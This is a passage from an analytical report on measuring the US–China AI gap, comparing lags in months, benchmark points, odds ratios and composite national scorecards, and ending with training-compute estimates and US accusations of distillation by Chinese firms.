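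The trouble with this unit is that it shrinks as a test saturates. Suppose the leader always has three times the follower's odds of answering correctly, while both improve:

| Follower's score | Leader's score | Gap as a share of the leader's score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75.0 | 33% |
| 90 | 96.4 | 7% |
| 97 | 99.0 | 2% |

A newspaper following these scores would report that the follower had almost caught up, though the leader's advantage on any given question hadn't changed.

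On LiveBench, however, Chinese models closed most of the distance, in odds as well as in percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 15 percent earlier in the year and 9 percent in May. Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026) gives 6 percent for June. If the leader scored about 80 when the gap was 15 percent, the best Chinese model scored about 68, and the odds ratio was about 1.9. By October the ratio was about 1.2.

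LiveBench may just be poor at separating the leading models. DeepSeek's model ranked sixth, so if Anthropic's was first, the top six models scored within 2.3 points of each other. Only three of the 15 ranked models were Chinese.

The size of a gap depends on the measure, even within one set of data. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), which drew on 447 models and three data sources in March, found a gap of anywhere from 1.4 to 6.8 percent depending on the metric. A single result can also be reported in ways that give readers very different impressions. In June, Fable 5 led GLM-5.2 by 60 to 51 on Artificial Analysis' index, a gap of 9 points, which is 15 percent of the leader's score and nearly 18 percent of the follower's. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* calls Fable 5 about 17 percent "cleverer" and says that a Western model comparable to GLM-5.2 came out about four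 months earlier.

### Eighteen points

The November gap of 65 to 47 is the largest in the table as a percentage, since 18 points are 28 percent of the leader's score. In August the gap on the same index was only three points. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 60 for both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and 63 for Claude Opus 5.

The gap therefore grew by 15 points in about three months, but nine of those points came with the index's move to version 5. The other six came afterward, when Claude Fable 5.2 raised the American score from 58 to 65 and K3.1 Pro went from 46 to 47. Only those six of the 18 points can count as evidence that China fell behind in the autumn.

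"Points" also mean different things across these sources. On Artificial Analysis' index, a point is a hundredth of the maximum weighted score. On Arena's and CAISI's scales, it is a change of about 0.6 percent in the odds. On Epoch's ECI, 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5. So Epoch's eight-point gap is much larger than Arena's 39-point gap.

### Epoch's way of counting months

A lag in months is easier to understand. It also stays the same when the capability scale is stretched or compressed, because this changes every gap in points but not which American model last matched a given Chinese one.

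For each date, Epoch AI finds the Chinese model with the highest ECI so far, and then the last date on which the best American model was no better. The time between the two dates is that day's lag. Epoch treats scores within one ECI point of each other as equal and leaves out the first model from each country because those models were probably not at the true frontier. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

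The one-point tolerance can change the measured lag substantially. In the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.00, and Z.ai's GLM-5.1, from April 7, 2026, has 149.94. This example treats Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 18, 2025, with a score of 153.45, as the first American model to clearly surpass GPT-5. With the tolerance, GLM-5.1 counts as level with GPT-5. The United States was last at that level the day before Gemini 3 Pro came out, so the lag is 4.6 months. Without the tolerance, GLM-5.1 falls 0.06 points short of GPT-5, so the lag is measured from August and comes to eight months.

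Two weeks later Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.60, clearly above GPT-5 and below Gemini 3 Pro. Both rules then give a lag of five months. The lag grows by a day each day until the follower releases a better model, so it would have been 6.3 months on May 28 if no better Chinese model had appeared by then.

The seven-month average summarizes past lags, so a reader also needs the latest one. The newest models in the table behind that average date from December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. By then the lag was already about eight months.

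Epoch's May update measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch had found that this gap closely resembles the one between China and the United States, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The update also replaces the one-point tolerance with a statistical test. Epoch redraws its benchmark scores at random many times, refits the index each time, and counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the refits. By that rule, the average lag from January to May 2026 was four months. It was six months if the open model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's.

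The 5 percent rule favors the follower, so less precise measurement makes the lag look shorter. K2.6's 90 percent interval runs from 148.4 to 159.3, and its upper end almost reaches the score of GPT-5.5 Pro (159.35), the strongest OpenAI model at the time. Six months is the better figure to quote as a best estimate, and four months as the shortest lag consistent with the data. The gap in points, which averaged eight with a 90 percent interval of seven to 11, does not have this bias.

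Epoch thinks its estimate may be too low for two other reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

### CAISI's trend lines

CAISI plots capability against date, draws a straight line through each country's frontier models, and reads the lag from the horizontal distance between the lines. It starts with OpenAI's o1, the first of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If the lines are parallel, the calculation is simple:

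lag in months = gap in points / points the American line gains per month

CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 800 points, performed about as well as GPT-5, released in August 2025. GPT-5.5 reached 1260 points in April 2026, so the American frontier gained roughly 460 points in eight and a half months, or 54 a month. At that rate, V4 Pro's margin of error of 28 points equals only about half a month either way.

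The straight line is a bigger source of doubt, because the frontier's rise has accelerated. The frontier rose by roughly 200 points in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, then by 261 in the 11 weeks between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Fitting a single line through both periods makes the estimated lag less sensitive to one lucky release, but also slower to reflect a real change.

CAISI shades a Working–Hotelling confidence band around each line. Any straight line that leaves the band at any point is incompatible with the data at the 95 percent level. The band allows for uncertainty about where the line runs, but not for the possibility that progress isn't a straight line or that other benchmarks would have given a different line.

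### Looking back and looking forward

Epoch and CAISI both measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Someone worried about a dangerous ability wants to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, which can be much longer.

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, worked out both for Kimi K3 on its release in July. The backward-looking lag has a practical difficulty, because K3's score rarely equals any American model's exactly. scaling01 therefore gave a range, using the nearest American models above and below K3, as well as a figure from fitted trend lines.

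| Lag for Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Backward, nearest models | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Backward, trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |
| Forward, trend lines | not calculated | 11 months (8.7 to 14.4) |

The forward estimate runs from April 7, 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos Preview, to March 7, 2027, when the Chinese trend line reaches that model's level. The latter date is just under eight months after K3's release. Both ECI scores behind the estimate are uncertain because scaling01 calculated K3's (155.5) from early benchmark results and converted Mythos Preview's (161) from Anthropic's own version of the index.

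The forward lag is longer because the follower's models are improving more slowly than the leader's. The backward lag is the gap divided by the leader's speed, and the forward lag is the gap divided by the follower's. scaling01 estimated that Anthropic was gaining about 25 ECI points a year and Z.ai about 16. At those speeds, a ten-point gap is a backward lag of 4.8 months and a forward lag of 7.5 months.

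The backward lag also ignores how far ahead the leader's newest model is. If an American company released an extraordinarily capable model tomorrow, the backward lag would grow by one day, just as it would without the release. Mythos Preview did not affect scaling01's backward estimate from the nearest models, because K3 was well below it.

UK AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the strongest closed models before open ones have the same abilities. Its estimate of four to seven months describes past lags. UK AISI warns that the estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which is the important question for defenders.

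The forward lag is known once the follower has caught up. *How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 benchmarks, measures lag this way and assigns the whole delay to the open model that ends it. In a comment on the original posting, one of the researchers explains that Kimi K2.5 therefore has a lag of ten months on one measure, although the model itself was less than ten months behind the frontier. Recording each delay when it ends lets the researchers compare recent months with earlier ones without bias, but it leaves out delays that haven't ended yet.

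### One model, five lags

A lag for a whole country hides large differences between kinds of work. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December and similar in cyber to Opus 4.6 from February. Other tests give other answers for the same model:

| Test | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| CAISI, cyber | about 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | about 6 months |
| UK AISI, simulated company network | almost 7 months |
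| WeirdML, unusual machine learning tasks | about 7 months |
| SimpleBench, common-sense trick questions | 12 months |

The figures for WeirdML and SimpleBench come from Hindustan Times, which also reports an exception. GLM-5.2 beat GPT-5.5, then two months old, on a new office-work test from Artificial Analysis that GLM-5.2 could not have trained for.

A category can have a short lag in months and a large gap in scores when its frontier has just moved quickly. Cyber has the shortest lag in this table, but CAISI's July scores showed a large American advantage in cyber. Both are correct because the cyber frontier jumped in April 2026, so the four months between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 contained an unusual amount of progress. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on its cyber scale.

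Private tests generally show a longer lag than public ones. In the 17-benchmark study, open models were eight to ten months behind on the eight private tests and four to six months behind on the nine public ones. Hindustan Times attributes this analysis to Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and presents it as a comparison of China with America, although the study compares open models with closed ones. Tveit Ihle's explanation is that Chinese laboratories, perhaps unwittingly, "teach to the test". However, the study has about 110 data points across its 17 benchmarks, too few to rule out that the private tests are harder.

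Press reports sometimes omit the capability being compared. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found in October that GLM-5.3's score on Epoch's cyber scale matched that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier. Tom's Hardware reported this as a six-to-seven-month gap "in intelligence".

### The case that the gap is closing

The best evidence that the gap is closing comes from evaluators who kept their tests the same. Using a subset of its short tasks that allows comparison over time, UK AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed the cyber frontier by six to ten months, and that the 2026 models trailed by four to seven. The middle of the range moved from eight months to five and a half, but the two ranges overlap and can't support an extrapolation to zero. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, a technology executive quoted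 in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, therefore goes too far in saying that "soon there won't be a gap at all".

CAISI's estimate of the overall lag also fell, from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April to six for GLM-5.2 in June. But between the two evaluations, CAISI dropped its abstract reasoning test, on which V4 Pro had done badly.

A Mozilla report from September gives the closing case a rate. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes its estimate, which uses METR's time horizons. Open models were 4.4 months behind, but their time horizon was doubling every 3.9 months, while that of closed models was doubling every 5.5. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a closed-model doubling. Open models gain 1/3.9 − 1/5.5, or about 0.075 of a doubling, every month, so they would catch up in about 11 months:

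0.8 / 0.075 ≈ 11

The projected crossing would come in August 2027. scaling01's trend lines for the Artificial Analysis index also cross in late 2027, but those for the ECI never do. Both projections assume that growth rates stay as they were in the summer of 2026, when Chinese laboratories had just had an exceptional few months. In July, Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard.

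scaling01 points out that a follower has the usual advantages, such as distillation, and that the Artificial Analysis tests measure visible skills that are easy to train for. scaling01 also concedes that picking the two fastest-growing Chinese laboratories introduces selection bias.

### The case that it is widening

The newest results support the opposite view. The highest ECI score was about 159 in late April. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 were tied at 166, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra above them. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 174, higher than the trend before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). To keep the gap at the spring's eight points, a Chinese developer would have needed a model at 166. K3's estimated score in July was about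 155.5, so its successor would have had to gain more than ten points in four months.

Some older comparisons also suggest that the gap between open and closed models has widened. The 17-benchmark study found that it was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Epoch's average lag for open models rose from three months for the period up to October 2025 to four months since January 2026, though Epoch calls that difference slight. Even Stanford's index, the usual source for the claim that the gap has closed, shows the best closed model's lead over the best open one on Arena growing from 0.5 percent in August 2024 to 3.3 percent.

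Tom's Hardware gives further reasons to expect a longer lag. The US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on renting chips in Asia to Chinese companies, and Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases because it has less computing power. Anthropic has strengthened its defenses against distillation, and such measures are reportedly affecting DeepSeek. Tom's Hardware concludes that the lag could grow to nine months, but it gives no calculation for that number, which is better read as a guess that the lag will grow.

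### Why both sides can be right

Some of the disagreement comes from using different units. Suppose the frontier gains one point a month and the follower is eight months behind, so the gap is eight points. If the frontier then speeds up to three points a month and the lag falls to four months, the gap grows to 12 points. An analyst measuring in months will report that the gap halved, while one measuring in points will report that it grew by half.

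Something like this seems to have happened in 2026. On December 3, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier, only days after the 18-point gap on Artificial Analysis' index. That lag of about three months is a little shorter than the four-month average that Epoch found for open models in early 2026. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, so Chinese open models are no longer the only ones that lag. The capability gap has probably grown since the summer, however, because American models have improved so quickly.

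The size of the gap also depends on which American models count. In June, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the United States had only a six- to nine-month lead, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Later that month, he called GLM-5.2 "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic", according to Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Both statements could be roughly true, because Fable 5 existed but was switched off at the time.

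Several forecasts can soon be checked. Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder, said in June that the company could match Fable before the first quarter of 2027. scaling01's trend for Moonshot reaches Mythos Preview's level on December 23, 2026, and its trend for Chinese models as a whole reaches that level in March 2027. If no Chinese model has reached an ECI of 161 by mid-June 2027, the end of scaling01's 90 percent range, Chinese progress will have been slower than the July trend, regardless of the backward lag at that point.

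## Combining categories into an overall verdict

A lag in months measures only what models can do. Many published verdicts on the AI race also cover chips, electricity, investment and adoption, so analysts must decide how far a lead in one area makes up for a deficit in another. They usually use a composite index, which weights several measures and combines them into a single number. Each step of the calculation can change who ranks first.

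Take two invented countries with these scores out of 100:

| Country | Models | Chips | Energy | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 85 | 40 | 50 |
| B | 75 | 45 | 90 | 80 |

### Putting measures on one range

Real measures don't come as scores out of 100. Investment comes in dollars, electricity in gigawatts and model ability in benchmark points, so the analyst first has to convert them. A common method is min-max scaling:

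scaled score = 100 × (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

Min-max scaling gives the best country in each category 100 and the worst 0, so every score depends on which countries are included. If only A and B are compared, A's 15-point lead in models and B's 40-point lead in chips both become 100-point leads, and the two countries tie at 50 when the categories have equal weight.

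Adding a third country, C, that comes last in every category breaks the tie between A and B. C scores 70 for models, 5 for chips, 10 for energy and 10 for adoption. Model scores now run only from 70 to 90, so B's 75 becomes 25 and A's 90 becomes 100. With equal weights, A now leads B by 73.7 to 68.8.

### Weighting

The original scores need no scaling. With equal weights, B wins:

A: (90 + 85 + 40 + 50) / 4 = 66.3

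B: (75 + 45 + 90 + 80) / 4 = 72.5

With weights of 40 percent each for models and chips and 10 percent each for energy and adoption, A wins:

A: 0.4 × 90 + 0.4 × 85 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.1 × 50 = 79

B: 0.4 × 75 + 0.4 × 45 + 0.1 × 90 + 0.1 × 80 = 65

Equal weights are a judgment that a point in energy is worth as much as a point in models. Their effect also depends on how the analyst divides the categories. Splitting energy into generation and transmission, with the energy scores carried over to both, would raise B's lead from about six points to 15.

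A sensitivity test shows how much the result depends on the weights. If models and chips split their combined weight equally, and energy and adoption do the same, A leads whenever models and chips together carry more than 59 percent of the total. Across all possible ways to divide the weight among the four categories, A leads in about 36 percent. That figure treats every division as equally reasonable, which they aren't, but it shows that changing the weights could reverse either country's lead.

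### Multiplying instead of adding

An average lets a high score make up for a low one, point for point. A geometric mean makes this harder. The analyst multiplies the four scores together and takes the fourth root:

A: (90 × 85 × 40 × 50)^(1/4) = 62.5

B: (75 × 45 × 90 × 80)^(1/4) = 70.2

Both totals fall, but A's falls further because its scores are more uneven. The geometric mean also increases more when a low score improves than when a high score improves by the same amount. Raising A's energy score from 40 to 50 adds 3.6 to its total, while raising its model score from 90 to 100 adds only 1.7. Under the ordinary average, either change would add 2.5.

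In this example, the choice of mean matters much less than the weights and changes the winner only when the scores are already close. With weights of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, A wins 70.5 to 70.0 using the arithmetic mean but loses 66.9 to 67.6 using the geometric mean.

A zero in any category makes a geometric mean zero. Min-max scaling gives a zero to whoever comes last in each category, so using the two methods together requires some adjustment. Scales with an arbitrary zero, such as Arena's ratings or CAISI's capability points, are also unsuitable for a geometric mean, because moving the zero could change the ranking.

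Even a geometric mean sometimes lets a high score offset too much of a low one. AI needs both chips and electricity. If the chip and energy scores measured usable capacity in the same unit, the lower score would set the limit, which is 40 for A and 45 for B. A's large lead in chips would then add no usable capacity until A built more power stations.

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates that by 2030 China will have enough spare electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centers running American hardware, more than double the projected American figure. Chinese AI chips need about 2.5 times as much energy for the same computing power, so with those chips the same electricity would provide the computing power of only about 110 gigawatts of American hardware. Even so, China would have plenty of power and too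 few chips. More power stations would raise its energy score, and therefore its average score, but would add almost nothing to its AI capacity.

### How much the models count

Four organizations have published scorecards that cover AI as a whole, and they treat models very differently. In the Stanford index, the quality of models hardly matters. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, ranked 36 countries on 42 indicators, which they grouped into eight "pillars" such as research, economy and infrastructure. Each indicator has a weight within its pillar, and each pillar has a weight in the total. Multiplying the two gives an indicator's share of the final score:

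| Indicator | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Number of notable AI models | 3.7% |
| Number of foundation models | 1.2% |
| Internet speed | 3.7% |
| AI degree programs taught in English (two indicators) | 5.7% |
| AI software projects on GitHub, and the stars users give them (two indicators) | 6.1% |

In the ranking, a country's internet speed has the same weight as the number of notable models it produces. A model qualifies as notable if, for example, it sets a record on a recognized benchmark or has many citations, but all notable models count equally, regardless of quality. In 2023 the United States produced 61 notable models and China 15. That difference accounts for only about three of the 30 points between the two countries, and China's lead in patents offsets about two points.

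Fattorini and colleagues gave foundation models a moderate weight because their sources are mostly in English and may miss models from non-English-speaking countries. They reduced the weights for education and responsible AI for similar reasons, though they consider both important. The weights therefore reflect both importance and data quality, and the totals don't show which of the two lowered a particular weight.

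Models are one of eight layers in Rhodium's scorecard, alongside raw materials, energy, semiconductors, cloud infrastructure, connectivity, devices and applications. Scores run from 0 (dependent) to 4 (dominant) and mostly come from market shares, so a 51 percent share of production scores 2.0. For models, Goujon and colleagues average a capability score with each side's share of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face. China gets 2.7 and the United States 2.5. Partner countries such as Japan, South Korea and the members of the European Union add 0.2 to the American score, which leads to a verdict of "parity".

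The capability scores can be inferred from these numbers. Chinese models had 41 percent of downloads in 2025 and American ones 31 percent, worth about 1.6 and 1.2 points. For the averages to come out at 2.7 and 2.5, both capability scores must be about 3.8. The study therefore scores the two countries as equally capable, although it cites Epoch's finding that Chinese models have trailed by three to 14 months since 2023. The method appendix gives a rule for converting market shares into points but none for benchmark scores. If the team divided one capability score by another, a gap of several months would nearly disappear, because Epoch's scale has an arbitrary zero.

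JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), written for the bank's corporate clients, has a still broader models category that covers data, model performance, supporting software, cost per token and market share. It argues that the gap is narrower than benchmarks suggest, since results in practice depend on prompts, tools and how well a company fits the model into its work. On software, it puts the United States well ahead in training frameworks, developer tools and cloud platforms.

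The argument about benchmarks is plausible for routine office work, where both countries' models usually succeed, but CAISI's measurements don't support it for harder work. The bank titled its copy of CAISI's May 2026 chart "Chinese Models Closing the Performance Gap", yet the top American model on the chart has about 14 times the odds of success of the best Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro also trailed badly on both held-out tests, so if any of CAISI's benchmarks were misleading, they were more likely the ones that showed a small gap.

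The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy group, scores each technology on five dimensions: innovation, industrial capacity, markets, talent and government leverage. Its analysts choose different measures for each technology. AI model performance would fall under innovation. SCSP presents the method as a trial run for a White House technology competition council that it has long wanted the government to create.

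### What the scorecards conclude

Stanford's index scored the United States at 70.06 and China at 40.17 for 2023. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data through 2024, and Aigazine reports the new scores as 78.60 and 36.95. The gap seems to have grown by about 12 points, but the team changed the set of indicators between the two releases. Min-max scaling also complicates the comparison, because China's score would fall if its investment doubled while America's tripled.

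These totals are hard to reconcile with the 2.7 percent gap in Arena ratings that the same Stanford group reported for March 2026 because the two measure different things. The index is scored on money, papers and supercomputers, so it shows how much AI activity a country has rather than how good its models are. According to The Next Web, the report that gave the Arena gap also put American private investment in AI at 23 times China's. The totals also depend on a country's size. When Fattorini and colleagues divided the 2023 figures by population, Luxembourg came first with 46.84 and the United States third with 27.29.

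JPMorganChase concludes that the United States has a meaningful overall lead, but that it is "narrower, more contested, and more fragile" than people assume. It finds the clearest American advantage in hardware and sees China's edge in energy growing. Its scorecard places each category on a line from US to Chinese advantage and marks where the category is heading over the medium term, so readers can tell a stable lead from a shrinking one.

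Rhodium publishes a verdict for each layer and no total. China dominates raw materials and devices and leads in energy. The United States and its partners dominate semiconductors, cloud infrastructure and applications, and have a slight edge in connectivity. Anyone can calculate the total that Rhodium left out, and it shows how much the framing matters:

| Average of Rhodium's layer scores | United States alone | United States and partners | China |
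|---|---|---|---|
| All eight layers, equal weights | 1.31 | 2.15 | 1.74 |
| Semiconductors, models and applications only | 2.03 | 3.00 | 1.37 |
| All eight layers, geometric mean | 0.68 | 1.75 | 1.49 |

China scores higher than the United States alone across the full stack, but lower on the three layers that US policymakers discuss most. When US partners are included, China scores lower on both measures. Across all possible weightings of the eight layers, the United States alone leads China in about 23 percent, and the United States with its partners leads in about 76 percent. This fits Rhodium's main argument that America needs a coalition to compete. But Rhodium chose which layers to include and which countries count as partners, and both choices favor its argument.

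The American score is also low because Rhodium assigns most production to the place where it happens. A chip that Nvidia designs in California and TSMC makes in Taiwan adds to the partners' semiconductor score. As a result, the United States gets 0.7 for semiconductors, barely above China's 0.6. Rhodium uses a different rule for models, which it assigns to the country where the developer has its headquarters.

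The verdict from a simple sum depends on how the categories are weighted, as it does with an elaborate index. In late 2025 the Wall Street Journal asked six experts to score the competition as an American football game at halftime, and all six had the United States ahead. Kevin Xu, who writes a newsletter on technology and China, explained one of the scores in *The AI Competition as a Football Game* (Xu, 2026). He rated five layers separately and added the ratings to get 29 to 25 for the United States. China won the energy layer 7 to 3, so counting energy twice would tie the score at 32.

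### Whether another team would get the same answer

Reproducing a scorecard can mean repeating the arithmetic or the judgments behind it. The arithmetic in Stanford's index is easy to repeat because the paper gives its formulas, weights and rule for missing data. Where a country has no value, it gets the median of all the countries, which can badly misplace a country that is far above or below the middle. Four senior members of the AI Index team each chose their own weights, and each published weight is the median of their four choices. Another four people would probably choose differently. The project's steering committee at the time included Jack Clark of Anthropic and James Manyika of Google, so people from the industry were advising a group that ranks countries partly by private investment in AI.

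To address the problem of choosing weights, Stanford lets users set each one on a slider from 0 to 10. This is more honest than presenting one set of weights as correct, but users rarely see how far a ranking would move unless they try many combinations, and newspapers report the default ranking. Stanford HAI promised in its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) to update the tool by the end of the year.

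Readers can partly check Rhodium's results from its published scores. Its five semiconductor scores for the United States and its partners are 3.5, 3.7, 2.0, 3.6 and 3.1, which average 3.2, as stated. However, much of the underlying data comes from commercial research firms, and because the rule for model capability is missing, an outsider couldn't recalculate that layer, which matters most here.

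SCSP's experts first rate each measure as being of high, medium or low importance. They then score both countries on it, from 1 for a negligible presence to 5 for setting the global benchmark. The weight given to each importance level can change which country leads. Suppose the United States scores 5 on one high-importance measure and 3, 2 and 2 on three medium ones, while China scores 3 on the first and 4 on each of the others. If "high" counts for one and a half times as much as "medium", China leads by 3.67 to 3.22. If it counts for three times as much, the United States leads by 3.67 to 3.50.

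| Scorecard | Models and software | Result | Could a second team reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 data | Counts of models and GitHub projects | US 70, China 40 | Arithmetic yes, weights no |
| SCSP | Measures that analysts choose for each technology | A label for each technology, no total | Only with the same experts' scores and weights |
| JPMorganChase | Performance, cost, market share and supporting software together | US ahead, by less than people assume | No |
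| Rhodium | Capability and downloads averaged; applications separate | Models at parity; other layers split | Mostly, except for model capability |

JPMorganChase's scorecard reflects its authors' "qualitative assessments", so readers who disagree with a placement have no calculation to check and can't find the step they disagree with. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) also relies on judgment to score countries' AI policies, but it ties each score to the legal provision that supports it and records what evidence was missing and when evidence collection stopped. It also keeps computing power and workforce size out of the policy score. A capability scorecard could work the same way, with a test result supporting each cell.

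### One number or a profile

A list of eight scores doesn't settle a government decision, such as whether to tighten chip controls, until someone weighs the scores against one another. If analysts leave the weighing to readers, nobody else can examine it. Publishing a total and the weights behind it at least lets critics propose different weights.

SCSP does not calculate an overall score, because doing so would lose the detail of its five dimensions and require assumptions about how much each one matters. But its experts still label each technology "US lead", "contested" or "China lead" based on how many dimensions each country leads and by how much, which requires the same assumptions. The labels also depend on a forecast. According to SCSP's *The Tech Scorecard Methodology*, "US lead" means that China would need structural changes or unexpected breakthroughs to close the gap within five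 years. By that definition, a four-month lag that never closes could count as a US lead, while a two-year lag that is closing quickly might not.

A total score can hide a weakness that matters more than everything else. RAND had good reason not to judge armed forces by their totals, and the same reasoning applies to supply chains. China produces about 79 percent of the world's germanium, which is essential to the cores of fiber-optic cables, and a rack of AI chips can need dozens of times as much fiber as an ordinary server rack. Any reasonable index would give germanium a tiny weight, but if China stopped exporting it, data centers elsewhere could face delays that no advantage in software would make up for.

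Averages also hide strengths. China's semiconductor score of 0.6 combines 0.3 for the most advanced chips with 1.7 for older ones, which go into cars, robots and power supplies. A policymaker who saw only the 0.6 might not realize that Chinese factories already have 40 percent of the world's capacity for older chips.

A report should therefore present the profile of category scores first and calculate a total only for a particular decision. Someone forecasting computing power in 2030, for instance, needs the smaller of two limits, chips and electricity, and an average of them would mislead. Whoever calculates a total should fix the weights before seeing the scores, as CAISI did with its choice of benchmarks, and publish the weights at which the leader changes. For countries A and B, the report should state that A leads only if models and chips together carry more than 59 percent of the weight.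 Two readers who would give them 65 and 80 percent can then see that their disagreement doesn't affect the result.

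## Missing and incomparable facts about models

Even with carefully chosen weights, a total score is only as reliable as the facts behind it, and many facts about AI models can't be used for comparison. Some are undisclosed because the developer keeps them private, as most American laboratories do with the size of their models. Some are unmeasured, so even the developer doesn't know them. Others are public, but the countries or laboratories being compared count them by different rules. A law can force a company to disclose what it knows, but unmeasured facts require new research, and figures that follow different rules need to be converted before anyone compares them.

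### Compute, size and training data

Developers of open-weight models often publish enough for outsiders to work out the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) makes it possible in two ways. One is to count the operations:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × tokens of training text

Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model reads a token, and adjusting the parameters afterward takes about four more. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

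6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

The other way to estimate training compute is to multiply the chip-hours by the chips' top speed and by the share of that speed they reached. V3's main training run took 2.66 million chip-hours on chips that can do about 10^15 operations a second, which comes to 9.6 × 10^24 operations at top speed. The chips ran at about a third of that speed. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours would have to guess that share, and guesses from 20 to 60 percent give totals from 1.9 to 5.8 × 10^24 operations.

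For closed models, outsiders usually have to guess the number of chips and the length of the run as well. Epoch AI grades the compute estimates in its database by how far off they could be, from roughly threefold to roughly thirtyfold in either direction. Even with threefold errors, two models with the same estimate could differ ninefold in actual compute. Developers also disagree about what to include in a compute figure. The calculation above covers only the initial training on text, not later stages in which a model practices on problems.

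Anyone can read the size of an open-weight model from its files, but a table could list DeepSeek-V3 at 671 billion parameters, its total, or at 37 billion, the number it uses for each token. Outsiders infer the size of a closed model from its price and speed. This is weak evidence, since a company can cut its price without shrinking the model.

Training data is the hardest of the three to estimate, because most developers on both sides keep it private and downloading a model's weights doesn't reveal it. Google published a 14-page summary of its Gemini 4 Argon model in October 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, could conclude from its account of training only that Google used the usual kinds of data and typical methods. Outsiders can check whether a model has memorized a particular benchmark, but they can't reconstruct all its training data, so contamination remains only a suspicion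 in cases like DeepSeek V4 Pro's strong scores on public tests.

### Training on another model's answers

Because developers keep training data private, outsiders also cannot tell how much a model learned from its rivals. In distillation, a developer sends large numbers of questions to a stronger model (the teacher), saves the answers and trains its own model (the student) to give similar ones. The developer needs only the teacher's answers, not its code or parameters, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling another developer's model without permission is disputed.

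On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI systems at an industrial scale since late 2024. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that the agencies listed which American systems each company had distilled and for what purpose, such as improving at mathematics or code review. According to WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*, the agencies also described a gray market of intermediaries that get around American companies' restrictions, and called distillation "the critical core" of the accused companies' model development.

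None of the six companies immediately answered reporters' questions, so the published replies came from the Chinese government. In Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), the Commerce Ministry calls the accusations groundless, says AI companies everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatens countermeasures. The Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance. Because the Commerce Ministry rejects the accusations but defends distillation, its reply leaves unclear how much the six companies use it.

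The "critical core" claim goes beyond the published evidence. The agencies inferred it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify the role of distillation in China's AI sector. The campaigns' scale is a poor guide to distillation's importance. Anthropic alleged that three Chinese laboratories had exchanged over 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. At 2,000 tokens each, these would total about 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2 percent of the text that V3 trained on. But developers use such data late in training, when a small amount of well-chosen material can change a model's abilities a great deal, so the small share doesn't show that distillation was unimportant.

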